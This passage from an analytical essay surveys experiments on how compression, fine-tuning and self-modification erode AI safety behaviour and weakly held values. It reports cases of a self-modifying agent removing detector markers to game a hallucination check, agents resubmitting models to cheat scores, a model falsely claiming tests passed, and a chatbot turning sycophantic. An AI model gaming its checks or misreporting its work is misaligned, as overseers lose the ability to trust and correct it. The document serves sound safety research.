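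Repair also takes resources. In Goertzel's Hyperon system, repair processes compete for attention with the system's other work. He warns that an attacker could destroy a goal just by starving its repair process of attention, so he recommends guaranteeing repair the minimum resources it needs. Even without an attacker, a weak value's repair process could get too little attention if the system gives attention to whatever matters most. Guaranteed resources could protect weak values as well as strong ones if each value gets its own guarantee, but a single guarantee for all repair work would still let repairs to strong values use most of the resources.

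Goertzel proposes to measure how much damage each value can survive by deleting parts of a copied system and timing its recovery, but he had not run these experiments when he wrote the essay. One of his readers objected that the repair mechanism measures only how far the system has moved from its current stable state, and cannot distinguish damage from a justified change of goals. This could also make a lost weak value harder to recover, because a system that has settled into a stable state without concern for birds may treat an attempt to restore that concern as damage and undo it.

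## Experiments on compressed and retrained neural networks

Engineers often alter a trained neural network to make it smaller or better at one task, and then check only its overall performance. Experiments on such networks show where damage occurs when nobody checks the parts separately. They are relevant to step 4 of the argument for selective loss, the assumption that unchecked errors are about as likely to affect weak values as strong ones. They aren't relevant to step 3, because people chose the alterations and the checks, whereas an agent that trains itself would choose how to divide the checking.

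### Rare and difficult cases

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers after *pruning*, which sets a chosen share of a network's parameters to zero, starting with the smallest. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning half of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.9 percent, but in 170 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Pruning 90 percent of the parameters still left accuracy at 72.6 percent, but the number of such classes rose to 637. Some classes did better than average, but the typical fall was much larger than the typical gain.

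*Quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, had a milder effect. One 8-bit method lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and affected 119 classes.

Overall accuracy hides such losses, as a total score hides the loss of the birds, because each class makes up only about a thousandth of the test images. The classes all count equally, so weight cannot explain which ones suffered, and difficulty is a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues identified sensitive images, those whose most common label changed after pruning. Unpruned networks classified only 40 percent of these correctly, compared with 77 percent of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent of the sensitive images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. In the terms of the earlier model, the sensitive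 images had a high unchecked risk, q. Some of the apparent damage may not have been real, because 20 percent of the sensitive images already had wrong or inadequate labels.

Rarity matters more directly when networks learn from other networks. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of earlier models and found that the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappeared. Researchers call this *model collapse*. *ForTIFAI* (2025) gives two causes. A model with finite capacity and data can only approximate the distribution it learns from. Common methods of generating text also favor the most probable wording, so even a perfect model would produce too few rare cases.

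A simple calculation shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose that each model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, then generates 1,000 examples that are the only training data for its successor. A case with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from those examples, and if it is absent, no later model can produce it. For a case with a frequency of 1 in 100, the chance is only about 1 in 23,000. If the process repeats forever, only one case eventually remains, and each case's chance of being that one equals its original share.

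This assumes that each generation's output completely replaces the earlier data. Collapse is then inevitable whatever the model's capacity, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026). By contrast, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the accumulated real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. The old data work like a backup of the agent's values, except that every successor automatically learns from the data.

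How often a value comes up in the training data can differ from how much weight the agent gives it. An agent might give enormous weight to preventing nuclear accidents, although hardly any of its training examples involve one, and very little to the polite greetings that open most of its conversations. Model collapse affects rare cases first, so it would threaten the concern about accidents before the greetings.

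### Whether safety behavior goes before ability

Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests. If the later training changes the network only slightly, compression might remove the refusals and leave the general abilities intact. Researchers have tested this mostly with quantization.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports tests of 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher than the original on text quality, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower. The compression methods AWQ and GPTQ produced seven of the nine versions. No version that used five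 or more bits per parameter showed this pattern.

The quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample texts to decide how to round a model's parameters. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantization method it tested weakened safety, even when the sample texts were harmless, because the methods are designed to preserve usefulness and often neglect safety. This closely resembles the process described in the argument for selective loss, except that engineers modify the system instead of the agent modifying itself.

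Rounding can also undo changes that developers deliberately made through training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work reporting that quantization can restore up to 83 percent of the sensitive information a model was trained to forget. This may be because the training changes each parameter only slightly, and rounding erases small changes, just as a fixed-point format rounds a very small weight to zero.

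Compressing only a model's key-value cache, its working memory of the conversation, can have similar effects. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent.

Other studies find little or no damage specific to safety. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models and collected about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded no more often against the 4-bit version than against the original. The clear damage was mostly in SmolLM3-3B, which originally had the weakest defenses and where the success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

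Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examined eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals after 4-bit quantization. But a small model can fail to refuse without providing anything harmful, and when the researchers calibrated their measurements against the judgments of two people, they found that harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points.

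Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested more directly whether refusal is unusually fragile. One of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 45.0 percent of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 34.8 percent for its 4-bit version. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests phrased in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant when Kaya wrote the first words of a harmful reply for it. The original continued the reply in 18.0 percent of cases and the 4-bit version in 24.2 percent. The third model showed no significant change.

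Kaya then replaced the rounding errors in the first two models with random errors of the same size. Across six random versions, compliance changed by an average of −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen. Both averages are close to zero, whereas compliance should have risen on average if almost any disturbance weakened refusal. The direction of the original changes depended on the particular rounding errors. When Kaya reversed those errors, the estimated changes also reversed, although neither reversal was statistically significant by itself.

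The studies sometimes conflict even about the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered refusals in Llama-3.2-3B by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance. They used different prompts and different AWQ versions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

So it is doubtful that compression generally destroys safety behavior before ability, but much clearer that a check on overall performance can miss a large change in either direction. In one of Kaya's tests, errors half the size of the real ones barely affected how well Llama predicted text, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

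### Weakly held answers

Developers train models hard to refuse harmful requests, so refusal may be a poor stand-in for a weakly held value. Answers that a model gives with little confidence may be a better one. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized versions of each on 13 sets of questions and prompts about social bias. Quantization changed a model's answer 10 to 20 percent of the time when the model was nearly undecided between the available answers, but less than 2 percent of the time on most question sets when it was confident. Training a model to be less certain before quantization made more of its answers change, which suggests that uncertainty was a cause of the changes.

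Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, but the changes mostly canceled out, so the overall score did not change significantly. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1 percent for others. Kaya cites a similar result from Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that quantization broke the refusals that a model held most weakly.

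This resembles the drift described earlier, where random errors of a fixed size are most likely to change the sign of the smallest weights. But an agent's confidence in a choice is different from the weight it gives to a value. An agent with only a slight concern for birds may be certain to save them when nothing else is at stake. It is undecided only when saving them would mean giving up something it values about as much, and small errors are most likely to change its behavior in those cases.

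### Protecting parameters by importance

Training a network on a new task often destroys its ability to do an old one, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Their method, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), protects each parameter in proportion to its estimated importance for the old task. (In the method's name, a weight is a parameter of the network.) It is therefore a working rule of the kind that the argument for selective loss describes, and it has three steps:

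1. Train the network on the old task and record the final setting of each parameter, θ*.
2. Estimate the importance of each parameter, F. For a sample of examples, measure how quickly the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer changes as the parameter changes. Square each result and take the average.
3. Train the network on the new task, but add a penalty for moving important parameters. If L is the loss on the new task, minimize L + (λ/2)·ΣF·(θ − θ*)², where the sum covers all parameters and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

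The penalty has a statistical justification. After training on the old task, some parameter settings are more plausible than others. EWC approximates their plausibility with a bell curve centered on θ*, which is narrow for important parameters and wide for unimportant ones. Up to the factor λ, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve.

A small example shows how unequal the protection is. Suppose that the new task would benefit most from moving a parameter by a distance D, and that its loss is half the square of the remaining distance to that point. Minimizing the sum of this loss and the penalty moves the parameter by

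D/(1 + λ·F).

With λ = 100, a parameter with an importance of 1 moves 1 percent of the way, while one with an importance of 0.001 moves 91 percent, almost as if it were unprotected. For important parameters, the movement is roughly inversely proportional to importance, as remaining risk was to weight in the earlier model.

A parameter that matters only for a rare part of the old task will have a low F, because F is an average over examples. If one example in a thousand concerns birds, a parameter used only for birds gets a thousandth of the importance it would have if every example depended on it equally. Estimating F from a small sample can make this worse. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough to estimate importance on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In the bird example, a random sample of 200 has an 82 percent chance of including no birds.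 EWC would then give that parameter an importance of zero and not protect it.

EWC can also underestimate the damage from changing several parameters together. As *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) explains, it keeps only the diagonal of the full importance matrix, so it scores each parameter separately. If an ability depends on the sum of 100 parameters, moving them all in the same direction does 100 times as much damage as EWC estimates. These weaknesses follow from the formula, not from measurements of trained networks. A review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), calls the method promising but says that several questions about its broader use and theoretical basis remain open.

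Engineers can avoid some of these problems by measuring importance for one purpose at a time. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization consistently weakened fairness and safety, and that safety declined most in languages other than English. Identifying the parameters that mattered most for fairness and safety, and preserving them during quantization, reduced the damage. An agent could protect its concern for birds in the same way, however little weight it gave that concern, as long as it knew it had the concern and could test for it.

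### Dispositions that change together

Protecting one value at a time works best if different values depend on different parameters. Retraining experiments suggest that they often share them.

Even retraining on harmless examples can make a model less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in models of standard design. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes two precautions: mixing safety examples into the new training, and keeping the parameters close to their original settings. How well the second works depends on how sensitive the model's behavior is to small changes from those settings.

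A much larger effect appeared when Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behavior, and 6 percent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

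Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. In *SoK* (2025), fine-tuning on toxic comments also affected programming, as the models wrote code that still worked but was less secure.

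But many models are resistant to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the effect while preserving at least 90 percent of the new skill. Misalignment and reduced truthfulness also did not always occur together. Of the 15 cases in which a model showed at least one of them, only five involved both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. It reports moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on the training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts.

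It is also unclear whether weaker dispositions degrade more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more during the insecure-code training, though they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Prasad and Pal, however, found the clearest damage from quantization in the weakest model.

If values share parts of a network, a weak value may survive because a strong one depends on the same parts. Suppose the concern for birds and the commitment to promises rely on a single feature. An error that destroys this feature loses 0.1 of all attainable value instead of 0.001, so even an agent that tests only the total score would notice the loss far sooner. Any protection for the commitment to promises would also protect the concern for birds.

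Repairs may spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, and found that even examples unrelated to alignment could help. An agent that noticed and repaired damage to its commitment to promises might therefore also restore its concern for birds. This is an inference from experiments on strongly trained dispositions. None of these studies measured whether a weak disposition survived because it shared a feature with a strong one.

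One fault could also damage many values if they share the same part of a network. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which has the same main title as the paper by Xu and colleagues, compares two models after 4-bit compression of their working memory. Compression turned 465 refusals into compliance in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose safety behavior depends heavily on the network's first layer, but only 50 in Mistral-7B, where that behavior is spread more widely.

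Sharing also means that a change aimed at one thing can damage another. An agent that had edited only how it writes code would see little reason to test its concern for birds afterward, yet the insecure-code experiments changed behavior unrelated to programming. Even a direct test might miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behavior. The model appeared aligned in standard tests, but it gave misaligned answers when its instructions placed it in a programming context, and it gave more of them when the mixture had contained more insecure code. Similarly, a successor could appear to care about birds in conversation but ignore them when writing the software that controls the wetland's pumps.

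## Experiments on AI agents that modify themselves

In the experiments on compression and retraining, people decided how to alter each network. Researchers have begun to study AI agents that alter themselves. These agents may train on problems they invent, keep notes on past work or edit their own code.

Some AI developers already hand much of the work on their next systems to current ones. According to Anthropic's own figures, published in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase that May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company adds that people still choose the goals and that AI systems cannot yet design and build their successors alone.

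### Agents rewarded only for their work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves in four ways: training the underlying model, adding to a memory, making tools and rearranging the steps of their work. All four were meant to help the agents succeed at more tasks. The researchers then measured whether the agents still refused harmful requests.

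The first agents used Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model alternates between inventing and solving coding problems while a program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, RedCode-Gen is a set of 160 requests for malicious code, and MATH500 is a mathematics test.

| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | Accuracy on MATH500 |
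|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

Training did the most damage to the behavior closest to the skill the models were practicing. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and only one afterward.

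The problems this model invented for itself contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues also trained the original model to imitate the self-play model's correct solutions, without self-play, and the original model's rate of safe responses fell even further, to 52.25 percent. They suspect that the pressure to do well on the task causes the drop in safety.

To see how the decline develops, the researchers trained two of the 7B models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. Small changes accumulated, as in drift, but purely random drift would have raised safety about as often as it lowered it.

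Training a computer-use agent on its own failures had similar effects. In one test, the agent completed an unsafe action in 39.5 percent of all risky situations before the training and 55.3 percent after. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent on phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent in tests involving CAPTCHAs.

The largest fall in refusals happened without any training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarizing strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code (99.4 percent) and produced harmful code for 1 (0.6 percent). With the strategies in its memory, it refused 87 (54.4 percent), produced harmful code for 33 (20.6 percent), and did neither for the other 40. On a sample of 50 bugs, the agent fixed 30 with the strategies and 23 without them.

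Adding notes is closer to learning than to a rewrite. The model's parameters stayed the same, so deleting the notes should restore the refusals. An agent could lose a value this way even if the part of it that holds the value is undamaged, because something else it has learned leads it to act differently.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models a written history of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, in which some kinds of action had earned good ratings. In one run, GPT-5 then acted against the interests of the user or the business in 14 of 40 new cases, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in 39. In one of the medical cases, the agent told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the histories, no model acted against the interests of the user or the business in any case.

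This kind of failure can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved stably until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Testing it every 50 rounds would not have revealed the problem until round 100.

Changing the sequence of steps also had a large effect. A method called AFlow began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B answered a coding question. After 20 rounds of optimization, the system made three separate attempts and then chose one. Accuracy on coding questions rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when the extra detail made it more harmful.

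The experiments on tools are less relevant here because they did not measure how the agents behaved before changing. Across eight models, agents made or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most cautious of six models refused in only 7.28 percent of cases to turn the project into a tool. These agents were careless about security, but they may have been so from the start.

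### How much the repairs restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. They trained the 7B model further on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. They gave the final step of the rearranged system an instruction to avoid unsafe solutions.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair | Share of the loss restored |
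|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The instruction about memories did not reduce the number of bugs the agent fixed in the sample of 50. For external tools, a request to assess safety also raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-235B from 7.28 to 69.0 percent. These repairs had little downside, and stronger ones might restore more of the lost safety.

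But people had to notice the damage first. The agents were not trying to keep their habit of refusing harmful requests, and nothing in their training or instructions gave them a reason to check for it. The loops that improved their work gave refusal a weight of zero, whereas a weak value has a small positive weight. These experiments show that self-modification can destroy things that nobody checks. Like the compression experiments, they are relevant to step 4 of the argument for selective loss but not to step 3.

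### Longer runs and other tests

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline over 500 steps of self-training, across three model families and two training methods. Refusal rates started at 96 to 99 percent, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and ended at around 70 to 75 percent. The paper predicts that longer training would do more damage. That may be right, but refusal rates had leveled off by the end of these runs.

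*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compare agents before and after they change, without tracing particular failures to particular changes. Some failures could therefore be due to chance or to something other than self-modification. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 159 refusals to 87. Other causes are harder to rule out, since long text in its context might make a model refuse less often, regardless of the text's content. Giving the agent irrelevant notes of the same length would help test whether length alone has this effect. In the customer-service simulation, at least, the logs link the collapse to one refund.

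In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how harm carries over from one task to the next. They gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks and let them save useful procedures as skills. They then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agents only harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm during the harmless tasks. The other six did not, so agents do not always use the unsafe skills they save. These agents had received malicious instructions, unlike the models that trained on their own harmless coding problems.

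Mao and colleagues propose checking each skill when the agent saves it and again when it retrieves it. The second check could catch an error that got past the first, but only if the agent later uses that skill. If an agent rarely acts on its concern for birds, the skills it uses to do so would rarely get the second check.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It begins with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a small program that gives the model tools. Each round has three steps:

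1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. Because the archive keeps earlier versions, a bad change does not end the run. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

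The system separately checks that agents can still edit code, since an agent that can't do so cannot improve further. Most other properties survive only if they raise the score or if the changes happen not to damage them. Self-modification can also improve an unmeasured property if it depends on the same skills as a measured one. For example, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although no Polyglot problem had influenced its development.

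Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behavior in the agents from their main experiments. But they warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, self-modification could make agents worse in that respect with each generation.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its results. For example, it reported that software tests had passed when it had never run them. The researchers added special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

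Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the model's false claims to have used tools. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model still made false claims, but the detector could no longer identify them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

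The earlier models of checking assume that a check either finds an error or misses it. But a rewrite can also disable the check, and choosing successors by their scores favors the rewrites that do. An agent that wanted to keep a value would have no reason to disable its own test on purpose, but it could do so by accident, for instance by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best result.

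In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the archive or the way it selects parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other designs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let a system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which could expose more of its checks to damage.

### Rewarding the property directly

Alignment can improve when agents are told to improve it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, invented claims and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and receive scores on three to five tests of that fault without seeing the test questions.

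The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the model trained with the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not optimized for. The methods mostly preserved general ability, because the researchers disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues' scoring rule helped because it prevented a large gain on one test from hiding a failure on another, as an ordinary average would have allowed. They calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test, then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that failed to improve even one test therefore scored zero overall.

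An agent could combine its values using a geometric mean, but this would make the loss of a weak value easier to see only if the agent counted all its values equally. Suppose a successor attains everything the agent wanted from theorems and promises but only 1 percent of what it wanted for the birds, which have a weight of 0.001. If the values are weighted, the geometric mean is 0.01^0.001, or about 0.995, so the loss is still almost invisible. If all three count equally, the mean is 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.22.

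Using a single test to target a property worked badly. When Chen and colleagues scored the agents on only one test of resistance to hidden instructions, the best method achieved 70.9 percent of the possible improvement on that test, but 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent on two others, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse. Similarly, an agent that tested its concern for birds in only one simulated wetland could end up with a successor that protects birds only there.

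In a further experiment, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The best accepted versions did not significantly worsen any of the ten. The safety score did not penalize refusing harmless requests, so a model could easily seem safer by refusing more often. The researchers had therefore set a separate limit on unnecessary refusals. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 broke this limit. The highest-scoring of them had a safety score of 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted version.

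This is good evidence for giving each value its own limit. The ten behaviors in the score improved together, but the search repeatedly reduced helpfulness, which the score did not include. A separate limit on helpfulness prevented this loss but lowered the score.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to an AI system building a stronger successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten faults. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The comparison covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

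The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

More basically, somebody must know what to test. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no test because they were "too minor in weaker models to justify evaluation", though they could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Here people make the choice that step 3 attributes to a self-modifying agent, which is to leave small matters unchecked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a successor is safe.

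### Whether weakly held dispositions fare worse

None of these studies gives an agent several values of different strengths and measures which ones survive. Two memory experiments by Shao and colleagues come closest. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which at first refused nearly every malicious request, lost 45 percent of its refusals. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell from 46.3 percent to 11.9 percent, a loss of 74 percent. The agent with the weaker initial tendency to refuse lost a larger share of its refusals, but the two agents used different models and kinds of memory, and either difference could explain the gap.

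*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* found that refusal rates declined similarly regardless of where they started. But all its models started with rates between 96 and 99 percent, a range too narrow to show much about weak dispositions.

The AFlow experiment suggests one way weakness could matter. If each of the three attempts independently refuses with probability r, and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, with probability r³. At the original refusal rate of 36.3 percent, that gives 4.8 percent, close to the 5.6 percent that Shao and colleagues measured. A starting rate of 99.4 percent would fall only to 98.2 percent. The same change to an agent's workflow would nearly eliminate a weak disposition and barely affect a strong one, even if both were checked equally carefully. The close match may be partly luck, because attempts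 at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much weight an agent gives to avoiding harm, because an agent might care a great deal about avoiding harm but often fail to recognize a harmful request.

A direct test of step 3 would need an agent that is trying to keep its values. Researchers could train a model to have several preferences, measure their strengths by the trade-offs it makes, and ask it to improve itself without losing any of them. They could allow it a fixed number of tests and record how it divides them among the preferences and which preferences survive. If the argument for selective loss is right, the weaker preferences should get fewer tests and disappear more often, and the difference should shrink when the agent can run as many tests as it wants.

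## Records from AI product updates, aviation software and genomes

Until someone runs such a test, the nearest substitutes are records of systems in which some parts already have more protection than others. AI companies test some properties of a new model more thoroughly than others. Aviation guidelines require more work on some software than on the rest, and natural selection preserves useful genes more reliably than nearly useless ones. In each case we can ask whether the more important parts had more protection, and whether the lightly protected parts failed more often.

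### A chatbot that began to flatter

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

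OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

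The company had tested the new version in four ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- Experts spent time talking with the model.
- A small group of users tried it, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The automated test results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. But no test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its written rules for the model discouraged it. Some of the experts felt the model was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test and trial results and launched the model.

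The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people approved of the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to win approval.

OpenAI did give more protection to the properties it then considered more important. It says that its review of general behavior was less robust and less formal than its review of the safety risks it tracked, and the property that failed was the one with less protection. However, step 3 of the argument for selective loss would require that OpenAI left out a sycophancy test to save effort, and the company doesn't say that it did. The cause also differed from a random copying error, since part of the training pushed directly against the property.

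OpenAI may also have underestimated how much the property mattered. It writes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception and unreliability. Testers' impressions can now block a launch even if the metrics are good.

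### What other developers' tests caught and missed

While training Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic lost a more heavily guarded property, the model's refusal to follow dangerous instructions. It had accidentally left out the only dataset in one stage of training with examples of harmful system prompts (the instructions a business gives a model before the conversation starts). Early versions would, for example, help plan terrorist attacks, according to Fortune (2025). Tests exposed this before the release, and restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. Anthropic did not think the missing data were the only cause, and also made several other changes to the training.

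So a loss in a closely tested property was found before release, while a loss in a loosely tested one reached the public. The argument for selective loss predicts this pattern, but two incidents at two companies are very weak evidence for it, and other incidents don't fit the pattern.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a loss of code quality from April 2026. Anthropic had added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing showed no decline, so the company released the change on April 16. It then ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them two models scored 3 percent lower with the instruction. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 and now runs a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions. The narrower tests had missed the small loss even though nobody had classed code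 quality as minor, since good code is the tool's whole purpose.

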